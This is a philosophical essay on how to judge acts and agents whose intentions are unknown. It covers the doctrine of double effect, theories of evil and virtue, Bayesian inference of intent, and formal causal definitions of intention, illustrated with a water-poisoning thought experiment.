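1. An enemy is about to murder an innocent man. A bystander could save him by shooting the enemy, but the gun's recoil would break several of her bones. That is enough of a sacrifice that she may refuse.
2. She would normally accept the injury. But she knows that surgeons could use the man's organs to save several people, so she decides to let him die.
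3. She then realises that the enemy might damage the organs. She shoots the man in the head herself, and breaks her bones anyway.

The man would have died at the same moment if the bystander had done nothing. By the counterfactual formula, she does him no harm, and he can't cite any effect on him as a reason against the shot. By Kamm's reasoning, he should have no complaint. Yet it seems clear that the bystander may not kill him, even though she could have let him die. Thomson and Kamm both think that killing is often worse than letting die, so they must accept that what the agent does can matter even when it leaves the victim no worse off. McMahan concludes that what the agent intends could matter in the same way.

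The argument damages Kamm's test, but it doesn't show that intention matters. A witness could see whether the bystander fired the gun, so a moral theory can take that into account without referring to her intentions. The case is more awkward for people who judge acts by outcomes alone. They have to say that shooting the man was better than letting the enemy shoot him, because his organs were more likely to survive.

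McMahan also attacks Scanlon's principle for war. He imagines an enemy state that holds regular referendums on the war and surrenders if support falls below a certain level. An "eliminationist" bomber kills enough supporters to end the war. If soldiers may kill civilians as a by-product of gaining a military advantage, which is valuable only as a way to win, McMahan doesn't see why they may not kill the same number to win directly. Scanlon could answer that the bomber's killing causes the victory rather than accompanying its cause, but a difference in causal order alone seems too slight to matter. McMahan cites Victor Tadros's argument that it would be no better for a falling asteroid to knock the trolley towards one person than to knock that person into the trolley's path.

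Cavanaugh considers it ad hoc to deny that terror can be a military advantage, since armies have often thought it was. Moschella objects that Scanlon assumes the rule about military targets without justifying it. Wołk defends Scanlon by arguing that his exceptions come from asking which principles nobody could reasonably reject, and that a theory of this kind naturally lacks a single unifying rule. This describes a method, but someone would still have to use it to show why victims could reject a rule permitting terror but not a rule permitting the same number of deaths beside a factory. Wołk also concedes that Scanlon's criticism succeeds only against an absolute form of the doctrine, in which it is always wrong to aim at an innocent person's death.

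### Kinds of act and particular acts

FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, replies that Thomson and other critics misunderstand the role of intention in the doctrine when they take it to make permissibility depend on the character of the person acting. He distinguishes between types and tokens. A type is a kind of act, such as giving a dying patient a large dose of morphine, and a token is a single instance of it, such as one doctor giving that dose on one afternoon.

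The distinction allows a defender to say that bombing the facility is a type of act pilots may perform, because a pilot could have a good enough reason for it without aiming at anyone's death. The terror bomber's own performance of the act can still be open to criticism. An adviser can then answer a pilot's request for advice by considering the facility and the hospital, without having to examine his intentions. *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect* (Frugé, 2019) takes up the same complaint, that it is absurd to tie permissibility to the agent's actual intention.

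If the doctrine depends on possible intentions, an observer can apply it without knowing what the agent actually intended. He need only ask whether anyone could have done this, in these circumstances, for a good and proportionate reason and without using the victims' deaths as a means. But the two bombers then get the same verdict on the type of act they perform, and many defenders of the doctrine, including McMahan, want it specifically to distinguish them.

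### How close is too close?

Even defenders of the doctrine of double effect disagree about whether someone who pushes the large man in front of the trolley intends to kill him. McMahan treats the death as the means of stopping the trolley. Moschella thinks we intend only our end and whatever we take to be necessary for reaching it. On her account, the means is only blocking the track with the man's body, and his death is a side effect. She still thinks the push is wrong, because it is unfair to force this on him.

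This narrow account might excuse the terror bomber. He could say that he needs the enemy to *believe* that the children are dead, and that their deaths are only a side effect of the most convincing way to bring that about. If we broaden the account so that agents intend whatever is inseparable from their means, the tactical bomber may also intend the deaths, since he can't destroy the facility without killing the children. Philosophers call the difficulty of drawing a line between the two cases the problem of closeness. Delaney, in *Two Cheers for “Closeness”*, says it is a common worry that what looks like an intended harm may really be an intended neutral effect closely tied to a foreseen harm. Roughley mentions an older version from Blaise Pascal, who accused the Jesuits of permitting almost anything by redirecting the agent's intention.

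*Intention and Wrongdoing* (2021), a book-length defence of the doctrine, grants that it is extremely difficult to find a criterion of closeness that is neither arbitrary nor open to counterexamples. But it argues that the problem is exaggerated and that the doctrine doesn't need such a criterion. Without one, defenders have to rely on judgement in cases like the large man's, where their judgements conflict.

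The problem of closeness arises even when we know everything the agent thought. Even if the terror bomber gave a complete and honest account of his plan, we might still not know whether to say that he intended the children to die or only to seem dead. Evidence about an agent's thoughts would therefore not always be enough to apply the doctrine.

### The consequences for an unknown agent

If Thomson, Kamm and Scanlon are right, we can decide whether an act was permissible without knowing the agent's intention. When the engineer and the poisoner in the water case add the same substance, on the same evidence and with the same duties, either both acts are permissible or neither is. The engineer deserves our trust and the poisoner doesn't, but that is a judgement about the agents rather than the act. An observer who can't tell which of them acted can therefore judge the act, but perhaps not the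 agent.

If intention does matter, an act may have a moral status that nobody can discover when the agent's intentions are unknown. McMahan notes that most people have thought a bad intention can make an otherwise permissible act wrong, but few have thought a good intention can make an act permissible if it would be wrong with a neutral one. So we can still call an act impermissible if its harm is out of proportion to its good, without knowing what the agent intended.

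Moschella's discussion of two arsonists supports this. Alan burns down a house for money, knowing that a person inside will die. Bobby takes money to kill the person inside, and does it by burning the house down. Only Bobby intends the death, but Moschella agrees with the doctrine's critics that the two are equally culpable. The doctrine says that an unintended harm *may* be acceptable if there is a proportionate reason for it, and Alan's fee is not a proportionate reason for a death.

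In the water case, suppose the agent knew that a health team was about to treat the water safely. The act then caused 50 deaths for no benefit, and it was wrong whether or not the agent intended them. Suppose instead that no safer treatment was available and the evidence favoured using the substance. If saving 950 lives on balance is a proportionate reason, the engineer acted permissibly and the poisoner did not. An observer who doesn't know which of them acted can say only that someone could have done this permissibly.

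Judging an agent by its effects may be enough for many practical purposes. McMahan describes a commander choosing between two pilots for a justified raid on a military facility. One has the right intentions but would probably miss the target. The other is an excellent pilot who would fly only to kill the children next door. McMahan thinks that the second pilot would act impermissibly, but that the commander may still send him because the raid's success matters far more than the pilot's reasons. McMahan would also rather save 101 people from accidentally falling off a cliff than save 100 from being pushed. But here he assumes that the murderer will afterwards be locked up and unable to hurt anyone else, which we can't assume about an unknown agent who is still at large.

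## From harmful acts to a malign agent

A commander picking a pilot for a single raid needs to know only how that raid is likely to go, but calling the pilot malign is also a claim about what he will do on other days. Philosophers have examined the step from judging an act to judging an agent most closely for *evil*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013), by Todd Calder, separates a broad sense of *evil*, which covers anything bad, even a toothache, from a narrow sense, which covers only the worst acts and characters. The theories below concern the narrow sense.

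### Evil without malice

Claudia Card based her theory of evil on atrocities, including the Holocaust, the My Lai massacre and the Tuskegee syphilis experiments. In *The Atrocity Paradigm* (2002), she defined an evil as a harm that meets three conditions:

1. It is reasonably foreseeable.
2. Somebody culpably inflicts, tolerates, aggravates or maintains it.
3. It deprives other people, or seriously risks depriving them, of the basics they need for a tolerable or decent life, or for a decent death.

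A life is tolerable in this sense if it is worth living for the person living it. Card (2003) points out in *Genocide and Social Death* that underpaying some people in a group whose salaries are all high is unjust but not evil, because nobody's life becomes unbearable. In *Confronting Evils* (2010) she replaced "culpably" with "inexcusable", defining evils as "reasonably foreseeable intolerable harms produced by inexcusable wrongs". The change helps the definition cover harms that many people produce together.

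Card deliberately left motive out of her theory of evil because she wanted it to focus on relieving victims' suffering, not on understanding perpetrators. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *From bad to worse* (2001), she said that wrongdoing can be negligent, reckless or callous, and that the harm distinguishes evil from ordinary wrongdoing. Perring's 2012 review of *Confronting Evils* notes that evil may even come from a group in which nobody is notably malicious.

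Card reports a dispute over whether the Soviet famine of the 1930s was a genocide. Some critics said it wasn't, because Stalin wanted grain to trade for industrial materials and did not want the deaths. Israel Charny replied that Stalin foresaw the deaths and that this was enough. Stalin's intent matters to that dispute because the United Nations defines genocide by an intent to destroy a group. The famine was still an evil under Card's definition if the deaths were foreseeable and the policy was inexcusable, whatever Stalin wanted. Beit-Arie (2024), in *Is Anthropogenic Climate Change Evil?*, applies Card's definition to climate change and concludes that it is an evil, even though hardly anyone who burns fuel intends to warm the planet.

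Other philosophers, such as McGinn in *The Uniformity of Evil*, require an evil act to be intentional. This excludes someone who destroys something good by accident and through no fault of his own. Card's definition excludes that person too, because it requires an inexcusable wrong. The two definitions differ over people who cause terrible harm through carelessness.

### Calder's objection

Calder argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Card's definition implicitly restricts motive. If people foresee an intolerable harm and have no moral justification for causing it, they must want something that doesn't justify the harm. The objection is weaker when the wrong is negligent, because a harm can be reasonably foreseeable even if the person who caused it didn't foresee it. The factory manager in the water case, who put a drum of waste into the supply without asking what was in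 it, may have had no attitude toward the deaths.

Keeping motive out of justification is harder. Suppose the evidence favoured using the substance, and the agent was the poisoner who hoped to kill the whole city. Saving 950 lives on balance might justify the act, but it wasn't his reason for acting. If a justification counts whenever the evidence supports it, the poisoner did no evil. But if it counts only when the agent acts on it, we have to know why he acted. Most people would probably insist on calling his act evil, and they can't base that judgment on its effects.

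Calder's own definition explicitly includes motive. To do evil, an agent must desire a victim's significant harm, or a state of affairs that can't exist without it, for an unworthy goal. A goal is unworthy if an outcome with both the goal and the harm would be no better than one with neither. The poisoner's goal is unworthy, but the engineer's goal in the water case is worthy because it is better for 50 people in the city to die than 1,000.

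The manager is a borderline case. Calder's definition of evil persons includes people who would realise they were pursuing someone's harm if they weren't deceiving themselves. By that standard, the manager's state of mind was evil only if he avoided asking about the drum because he suspected the answer. Card's definition can apply whatever his reason for not asking, as long as he ought to have asked. An observer who has the drum, the report on its contents and the death toll can therefore establish much of what Card's definition requires, but can't tell whether the manager meets Calder's.

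In *Evil and Feminist Ethics*, Calder (2022) also objects that Card's theory doesn't distinguish evil action from complicity in evil, and so classifies some merely wrongful acts as evil. He adds the condition that the agent must be close to the victim or the harm. Distinguishing evil action from complicity is a problem for any classification by effects, because a clerk who stamps a deportation order and the guard who carries it out both contribute to the same deaths.

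### Why a hurricane isn't evil

A hurricane can leave thousands of people without food, clean water or shelter, and forecasters can predict it. It meets two of Card's three conditions for an evil, but it isn't one because nobody inflicts it. Card allowed that people who think a higher power sent the hurricane could consistently call it evil. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everyone who writes on the subject accepts that only morally responsible agents can perform evil actions, which rules out storms and rattlesnakes.

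English speakers already apply *malign* to lesions and the influence of planets, so the word can be used where *evil*, in this sense, cannot. Suppose a flood destroys a village below a dam, and nobody knows whether the gates failed or the operator opened them. The villagers can call the flood malign without waiting for an inquiry, but they can call it an evil act only if somebody opened the gates and was responsible for doing so.

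When we call an unknown agent malign because of its effects, we claim no more about it than when we call a flood malign. But the word also suggests hatred, so a listener may think someone has discovered ill will. An observer can avoid this by saying "malign in its effects".

### Regular conduct or disposition

An agent who does evil once is not automatically an evil person. Theorists disagree about whether certain actions, feelings or motives make a person evil. They also disagree about whether an evil person must regularly act, feel or be motivated in that way, or need only be disposed to.

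The philosopher John Kekes holds that evil people are regular sources of evil. This suits an observer who can see only an agent's effects, because regular conduct leaves a record. But Luke Russell objects that a killer who broods for years and then murders many people in one afternoon is evil, although almost every day of her life was harmless. A defender of Kekes can answer that she had evil desires every day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of someone stranded on a desert island. He is so busy surviving that he stops having cruel desires, but they would return as soon as he saw a possible victim.

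Such cases favour defining an evil person by their dispositions, but the relevant dispositions may be too common. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, most volunteers were willing to give an innocent person what they believed were dangerous electric shocks when a researcher told them to. If that disposition makes someone evil, most of us are evil. Russell therefore counts only a strong disposition to do evil in conditions that favour autonomy, where nobody deceives, threatens, coerces or pressures the agent. Calder doubts that this restriction is needed, because Milgram had surprised his volunteers and many of them might have refused to come back for a second session. If so, their disposition was never strong.

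Barry, in *Evil Actions, Evildoers, and Evil People*, defends the view that an evil person is simply someone disposed to perform evil actions. One of his arguments is that we identify evil people mainly by what they do. But he also thinks that an action isn't evil if the agent feels remorse while performing it, and he infers from the nightmares, drinking and depression of many perpetrators of genocide that they weren't evildoers. This protects ordinary people from the label, but it has a serious drawback, because genocide was Card's model of evil and remorse doesn't undo the killings. It also means that someone with a full record of the killings would still have to find out how the killers felt before judging whether they were evildoers.

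Judging an agent by its effects is also difficult when some are good and others are harmful. Calder's example is Bob, who frequently tortures children for fun but also volunteers at a home for the elderly out of real compassion. Daniel Haybron's theory, on which evil people almost always lack concern for others, implies that Bob isn't evil. If we judged Bob by the sum of his effects, we would have to call him benign if he did enough good for the elderly. An outcome-relative classification can avoid this by applying the rule against serious harm instead of adding up effects. It can also describe Bob as malign to children and benign to the elderly, which is more useful to anyone deciding where he should be allowed to work.

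### The harmless sadist

Any account that judges agents by their effects has to deal with a person who is full of malice but does no harm. Stanley Benn described a man who is conscious but completely paralysed and unable to communicate, and who spends his life hating the people around him and enjoying their misfortunes. Haybron added a hateful coward who never acts on his hatred because he fears divine punishment. Benn and Haybron think both men are evil.

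Barry replies that these men do have a disposition to do evil, but that something masks it. A crystal vase packed in bubble wrap is still fragile, and a poison is still lethal when there is an antidote on the table. Likewise, paralysis doesn't make the hateful man any less vicious. Barry adds that dispositions come in clusters. A real counterexample would be a sadist who enjoys other people's agony enormously but would never move his hand an inch to the left to prolong it, and Barry finds such a person hard to imagine.

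This reply may save the view that evil people are disposed to do evil, but it doesn't help an observer who can see only effects. We know that a packed vase is fragile because we have seen other vases break, but if the paralysed man can't communicate, his record is the same as a paralysed saint's.

Feelings are not a reliable guide either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who routinely runs down pedestrians out of indifference, feels nothing about it, and surely counts as evil. It also describes John, who can't help enjoying other people's pain, is horrified by his own pleasure, and deserves pity.

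Under an outcome-relative classification, the harmless sadist is not malign. This describes his influence correctly, though it is an odd description of his character. His nurses would like to know whether he is a sadist, but they don't need protection from him as long as he stays paralysed.

### Virtue without good intentions

Julia Driver's *Uneasy Virtue* (2001) is the best-known attempt to judge character by effects. Driver begins with Aristotle's view that virtuous people know what they are doing and choose it for its own sake. She argues that modesty is a counterexample, because modest people underestimate themselves to some degree and would stop being modest if they knew exactly how good they were. Similarly, people with what she calls blind charity don't see others' faults. If modesty and blind charity are virtues, virtue doesn't require knowledge.

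Driver then argues that moral virtue doesn't require good intentions either. On her account, a trait is a moral virtue if it systematically produces good effects, whatever the person's state of mind. Flukes don't count. Generosity is still a virtue if a gift happens to pay for a murder weapon, because gifts usually help. In one of her examples, the members of an imaginary species live much longer if somebody beats them at one exact age in childhood, and some adults have a strong desire to beat children of that age. By her definition, that desire is a virtue in their world.

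Many readers will treat that example as a refutation. If the adults enjoy hitting children, they seem no better than other sadists, just lucky in their biology. Calder has argued that we judge virtue and vice by a person's psychology, not by effects. Driver can answer that we admire kind motives because kindness usually helps people, and that the beatings disgust us because in our world they do only harm. This explains the disgust well, but it doesn't show that the disgust is a mistake.

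Driver's approach also lets us condemn the harmless sadist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that malicious desires lead to significant harm for most people most of the time. We can then call the sadist's malice a vice because of what malice does in general. But this requires knowing that he is malicious. When an agent's intentions are unknown, we have only its own effects to judge by, and we don't know whether it belongs with the malicious.

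In *Virtue Consequentialism* (2005), Ben Bradley argued that calling a trait a virtue implicitly compares it with another trait. A doctor's mild impatience might have good effects compared with laziness but bad effects compared with calm efficiency. The problem of choosing a baseline therefore arises for traits as well as acts. Bradley also thought that whether a trait is a virtue can depend partly on the effects it would have in circumstances that never arise. Otherwise a change in the weather could turn a virtue into a vice, which would be a form of moral luck.

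### Bees, bakers and opium

Bernard Mandeville's *The Fable of the Bees* (1714) contains a poem about a rich hive whose members are vain, greedy and dishonest. Their luxury and pride give work to millions. When the bees complain about the cheating, a god makes them honest, and many trades collapse because nobody needs them any more. The few remaining bees move into a hollow tree. Mandeville's subtitle was *Private Vices, Publick Benefits*, though he added that it takes a skilful politician to turn the vices into benefits.

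Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that we expect our dinner from the butcher, the brewer and the baker because of their regard for their own interest, not because of their benevolence. Their tendency, meaning the effects they produce over many occasions in a given environment, is benign. But that tendency depends largely on the environment, in which customers can leave a baker who sells bad bread for another. Smith also observed that people in the same trade seldom meet without conspiring to raise prices.

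Smith described much worse behaviour by officials of the East India Company, who traded on their own account in places that the Company ruled. An official with opium to sell might order a peasant to plough up a field of poppies to keep the price high. If he expected a large profit from growing more, he might have a rice field ploughed up for poppies. These officials wanted to make money, as the baker does. Smith wrote that he blamed the system of government and "not the character of those who have acted in it".

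A small calculation shows how the environment can reverse a verdict. Suppose a grain dealer is worth 2 units a year to a town when he has competitors, compared with having no dealer at all. In a year when he has none, he buys up the harvest and lets some of it rot to raise the price, which costs the town 3 units. If *p* is the proportion of years with competition, his average effect per year is:

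2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 3

He is benign on average if there is competition in more than 60% of years. With the same motives, he does an average of 1.5 units of net good a year in a town with competition in 90% of years, and 0.5 units of net harm a year in a town with competition in half of them.

When we call an agent benign by its tendency, we have to say in what circumstances. A town that has known the dealer for 20 years, during which he always had competitors, has good evidence that he is benign under competition. It has little evidence about what he will do after his last rival goes bankrupt, unless somebody knows that he cares only about money.

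### Malefactors

In the forum post *Enemies vs Malefactors* (2023), Nate Soares, writing as So8res, argued that communities should worry less about what harmful members intend. His main example is Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and gave money to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources. After FTX collapsed, members of the movement argued about whether he had exploited them deliberately or had meant well but been reckless.

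Soares suspects that this is a false choice. He thinks most people who exploit a community have no explicit plan to do so, even privately. They tell themselves stories in which their behaviour is fine, and may sincerely try to live by the community's values while they follow incentives towards its money. People who look out only for deliberate villains will miss most of the harm. He suggests the word *malefactor* for someone with a pattern of ill effects, whatever the intent, and thinks a community should defend itself against malefactors because of that pattern alone. He would treat arguments about whether they are malicious as recreation, except in clear cases such as spies.

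One commenter on *Enemies vs Malefactors* agreed that stopping the harm comes first but thought the cause matters when choosing a remedy. He had raced bicycles with a man who once accepted a drink from a rider on another team and threw the half-full bottle into a ditch. The man was close to losing his place on the team when the person in charge talked to him. It turned out he had badly misunderstood the sport's norms, and he apologised and behaved much better afterwards. The team also learned that it had done too little to teach new riders those norms.

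Another commenter proposed a test that needs no access to anyone's thoughts. Mistakes are probably honest if they stop after somebody corrects them, but if they continue and keep steering events the same way, they show what he calls algorithmic intent, which is a prediction about how behaviour will respond to intervention. The cyclist would have passed this test. It works less well in a case that a third commenter described, in which a person fixed each mistake when people complained and then hurt someone in a new way. That commenter thought that after about three rounds the community should tell such a person to stop altogether.

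Another objection is to the word *maleficence*, which Soares uses for a malefactor's state of mind, though he says that state need not be malevolent. A commenter replied that the word still sounds malevolent when applied to people who are catastrophically incompetent, and that the whole idea risks encouraging witch-hunts. A defender of Soares answered that people who understand his point will worry more about witch-hunts, because most of those who join one are sure that they mean well. The word *evil* has caused similar trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some people take it to imply malevolence and others don't, so a speaker can condemn someone more harshly than they meant to.

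Soares admits he doesn't know how to strengthen a community's defences without hurting innocent people. Suppose 10 people in a community of 1,000 regularly do harm, and the community expels anyone whose name comes up in two bad incidents. If this rule catches 8 of the 10 but also 2% of the other 990, the community expels about 28 people, of whom about 20 are merely unlucky or clumsy. The rule is far too inaccurate to justify expulsion, but it might be a reasonable way to decide whose accounts to audit.

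### Protection, blame and prediction

These disagreements are easier to resolve if we ask why someone wants to classify an agent. Soares wants to protect a community. Calder is mostly interested in condemnation, and the commenter who told the cyclist story wanted to know what the man would do if someone spoke to him. Protection, blame and prediction require different information. The table applies these three purposes to four agents who might have added the substance in the water case, assuming that the evidence at the time favoured using it and that nothing safer was available.

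| Agent | Protection tonight | Blame | Likely conduct in the next city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who foresaw some deaths | Guard the waterworks | None, if the lives saved justify the act | Looks for a safer treatment |
| Poisoner who meant to kill everyone | Guard the waterworks | For attempted mass murder | Brings a stronger poison |
| Manager who never asked what was in the drum | Guard the waterworks | For negligence at least | Dumps whatever is in the next drum |
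| Sleepwalker | Guard the waterworks | None | Nothing that anyone could predict |

People can have good reason to protect themselves from an agent without knowing its intentions. The city has good reason to keep an unknown person from putting more chemicals in its water, even if the first dose saved lives. The agent doesn't have to be responsible for what it does, either. Susan Wolf imagined Jojo, the son of a cruel dictator, who grows up sharing his father's values and has innocent people tortured. She argues that he isn't responsible, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that this is wrong. His subjects still have as much reason to keep away from him as they would if he were responsible. But because protective measures can harm the agent too, the case for them gets weaker as they get more severe. Locking up an innocent engineer for life would take almost everything from her,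 so it is harder to justify than guarding a pumping station, which would do her very little harm.

Blame requires some knowledge of the agent's mind, though not always of its intentions. In *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, a shot fired into bushes kills a man nobody had reason to think was there. On Calder's account of the scene, the person who fired isn't to blame for the death. If he had known that beaters were working in the bushes, he would have been to blame even if he hadn't wanted to hit anyone. A critic therefore has to establish that the agent is capable of being responsible at all, and what it knew or should have known. To blame it for malice, the critic also has to establish what it wanted.

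How much we need to know about an agent's intentions to predict what it will do depends on how much its circumstances will change. If the agent keeps working in the same city under the same rules, its record may be the best guide available, as it is for the baker. The record is a poor guide when the agent gains new powers or loses the rivals and inspectors who kept it in check. The poisoner and the engineer have identical records after one night, but someone who knew their intentions would expect very different things from them if the city gave each a laboratory.

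## Inferring an unknown intention from what an agent does

The engineer and the poisoner in the water case leave the same death toll, but the toll is still evidence about which of them acted, because people who want to save a city usually save more lives than people who want to destroy it. Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, lets an observer put a number on this. For two rival hypotheses it has a simple form:

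odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Evidence with a ratio of 1 does not change the odds.

### The water case in odds

Suppose the agent was either a poisoner or a helper, and that among people who put unknown substances into a city's water there is one poisoner for every 99 helpers. The observer learns that the act led to 950 fewer deaths, which is ten times more likely if the agent was a helper. The observer then learns that the agent worked at night and told nobody, which is twenty times more likely if the agent was a poisoner.

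| Evidence | Likelihood ratio, poisoner to helper | Odds of a poisoner | Probability of a poisoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 950 fewer deaths | 1/10 | 1 to 990 | 0.1% |
| Secrecy | 20 | 20 to 990 | 2% |

There were so many more helpers to begin with that most people who creep into a waterworks at night are still helpers. This is why the figure is only 2%, lower than many people would expect.

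The result depends heavily on the starting odds. If the city had received a threat the day before and we had started at even odds, the same evidence would give a 67% probability that the agent was a poisoner. The starting odds come from what we know about people who tamper with water supplies, not from anything the agent did that night, and most cities have never had such a case. Two observers who agree about all the evidence can therefore still reach different conclusions about the agent's intention.

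The calculation also leaves out the factory manager and the sleepwalker. Including them wouldn't change the odds between poisoner and helper, but it would lower the probability of each, so an agent who probably isn't a poisoner may not be a helper either.

### Incompetence and disguise

The factor of ten assumes that poisoners are competent. Suppose that helpers get a good result in 80% of cities, competent poisoners in 8%, and incompetent poisoners, who often pick the wrong substance, in 40%. If half of all poisoners are incompetent, a poisoner's overall chance of a good result is 24%. A helper is then only 3.3 times as likely as a poisoner to get a good result, and the final probability that the agent is a poisoner is nearly 6% instead of 2%. Similarly, a disaster is weaker evidence of malice if many helpers are clumsy.

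Repeated acts reduce this problem, because lucky results are unlikely to keep recurring. If an agent treats the water in five cities and all five turn out well, a helper is about 64 times more likely than a poisoner to produce that record, even though half of the poisoners are incompetent. This assumes that the five results are independent. If all five treatments came from one mislabelled drum, they would be closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

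Repeated good results are much weaker evidence of good intentions when an agent may be disguising bad ones. A poisoner who hopes to be put in charge of the capital's reservoir has good reason to treat five small cities well first. If one poisoner in ten can imitate a helper perfectly, a helper is at most ten times as likely as a poisoner to produce an unbroken run of good results, however long the run. If the odds that the agent is a poisoner start at 1 to 99, good results alone can't lower them below 1 to 990. A careful impostor would also work in the open, so openness would be weaker evidence of goodwill.

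An impostor's actions would be more useful evidence of his intentions if maintaining his disguise meant giving up something he wanted, or if he thought nobody would find out.

An agent's response to correction can also be more informative than another good result. Suppose the city tells the agent about the 50 deaths and offers a safe treatment. If 90% of helpers would switch to it, but only 30% of poisoners would (to avoid suspicion), then a poisoner is seven times as likely as a helper to refuse. A refusal would raise the probability in the table that the agent is a poisoner from 2% to about 12%, while switching would lower it to about 0.7%. The offer works as a test because a helper caused the deaths for lack of a safer treatment and no longer has that reason.

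### Formal definitions of intention

Several writers have based definitions of intention on changes of this kind. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, begin with the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the act made no difference to that outcome. They describe an agent by the probabilities it gives to different causal models of the world and the utility it assigns to each way things could turn out, and assume that it maximises expected utility.

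The agent intends to affect the outcomes *O* by doing *a* if there is a set *O′* that contains *O* and meets two conditions:

1. EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, with *O′* fixed as *a* would have left it), for some alternative act *a′* in a chosen reference set.
2. No smaller part of *O′* meets the first condition.

In other words, once the outcomes in *O′* are secure, the agent has no remaining reason to prefer *a*.

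Suppose the engineer in the water case loses one unit of utility for each death, and her only alternative is to do nothing. Acting scores −50. If the infection were going to end anyway, doing nothing would score 0, so she would not act. She therefore intended to end the infection. If instead the 50 were going to die anyway, doing nothing would score −1,050, because the infection would also kill its 1,000 victims. She would still act, so she didn't intend the 50 deaths. The poisoner wants everyone dead and expects to kill them. If they were all going to die anyway, staying at home would suit him just as well, so he intended the deaths.

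The definition uses sets of outcomes because an agent can have two reasons, each sufficient on its own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe Louis, who plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are going to have lunch and gains 50 units of utility from each death. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Testing one death at a time would therefore imply that he intended neither. He loses his reason to plant the bomb only if both deaths are certain anyway.

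On one account, an agent intended a particular result only if it was the best of the results the agent thought possible. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives. If the patient dies on the table, the surgeon didn't intend the death, because survival was the better possibility.

The verdict on what an agent intended depends on how we describe the situation. In the looped trolley case, the trolley stops only if it hits the man on the side track. If we treat the hit and his death as two events, the bystander intends the hit but not the death, whereas if we treat them as one, she intends the death. This is the problem of closeness, restated as a choice of variables. The verdict also depends on the reference set, the alternatives with which we compare the action. Suppose someone takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends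 both results if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay.

Ashton offers a definition that courts could use without choosing a particular mathematical model. An agent directly intends a result of an act if:

1. It could have acted differently.
2. It can observe or infer the result.
3. It could foresee that the act might cause the result.
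4. It aimed at the result, or had an alternative that it thought less likely to cause it.

The second half of the fourth condition, which Ashton calls implicit aim, is the counterfactual test. He defends it as a description of what courts already do. If someone knowingly points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires, we don't need a confession to conclude that he meant harm. But the test seems too broad. The engineer could have left the water alone, which was less likely to kill the 50, so she would count as directly intending their deaths. A dental patient could have stayed home, so the test would also count her as directly intending the pain, though Ashton treats that pain as a side effect.

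His definition of oblique intention is more useful to an observer who doesn't know what an agent wanted. It covers results the agent thought almost certain to follow from the act, or from achieving the agent's aim. Suppose a man bombs an aircraft for the insurance money, but his bomb is unreliable. The passengers will probably live, but they will almost certainly die if his plan succeeds, so he still obliquely intends their deaths. When a death is almost certain to follow from the act itself, a court needs to establish only that the agent had some aim, not what it was.

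Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, revise Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention. In their version, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an act if another act would be just as good for the agent, were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were certain to get the money anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

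Ward and colleagues find two faults in the earlier definition of intending a particular result. It can count agents as intending outcomes they know they can't influence, and it can leave out the outcome that was their reason for acting. Both faults arise because the definition requires an intended result to be the best one possible. In their example, a program chooses videos to keep a user watching. The best outcome for the program is for the user to fall asleep with the app on, though it can't make this happen. Under the earlier definition, the program intends the user to "watch" only while asleep, and not when it has chosen a video the user wants to see.

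They repair the definition by considering each way that chance could turn out separately, and counting an outcome as intended only where the agent's choice made a difference to it. They prove that an agent then intends only what it causes, according to its own picture of the world. But the repaired definition still works by fixing variables, so we still have to decide whether the hit and the death are one event or two.

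### Testing intentions by changing the circumstances

These definitions require us to know what the agent believes and wants, but an observer of an unknown agent doesn't know this. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which we guarantee an outcome in the real world and watch whether the agent changes what it does. If it does, the outcome was part of its reason for acting. They prove that this test gives the same answers as their main definition if the agent always does what is best for it, however we change its circumstances, and follows its original plan only when that plan is strictly better than the alternative.

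In the water case, three changes would be enough to tell the four possible agents apart, if they all knew about the changes.

| Change | Engineer | Poisoner | Factory manager | Sleepwalker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A health team has already ended the infection | Stays at home | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| A waste company offers to take the drum for nothing | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Stays at home | Goes ahead |
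| Everyone is drinking bottled water | Stays at home | Stays at home | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

No single row is enough to identify the poisoner, but only he stops for the bottled water and nothing else. The sleepwalker's behavior never changes, as we should expect of someone with no relevant intention.

The test is harder to run in practice. It works only on agents who will act again, because we can't repeat a past act under new conditions. A change may also alter more than we meant it to. If the city announces that the water is already safe, the poisoner may stay at home because he suspects that the police are watching. Ward and colleagues found a similar ambiguity when they tested a language model. Its behaviour changed, but the reason could have been either a new goal or a new understanding of the request. The behavioural definition is also very permissive. A thermostat would count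 as intending to warm a room because it stops heating a room that is already warm. Ward and colleagues think the definition is more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent.

### The chairman and the environment

Ordinary judgements about intention may follow none of these definitions. In an experiment published in 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In both, a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits. The programme will also harm the environment in one story and help it in the other. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment at all and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers or benefits as predicted.

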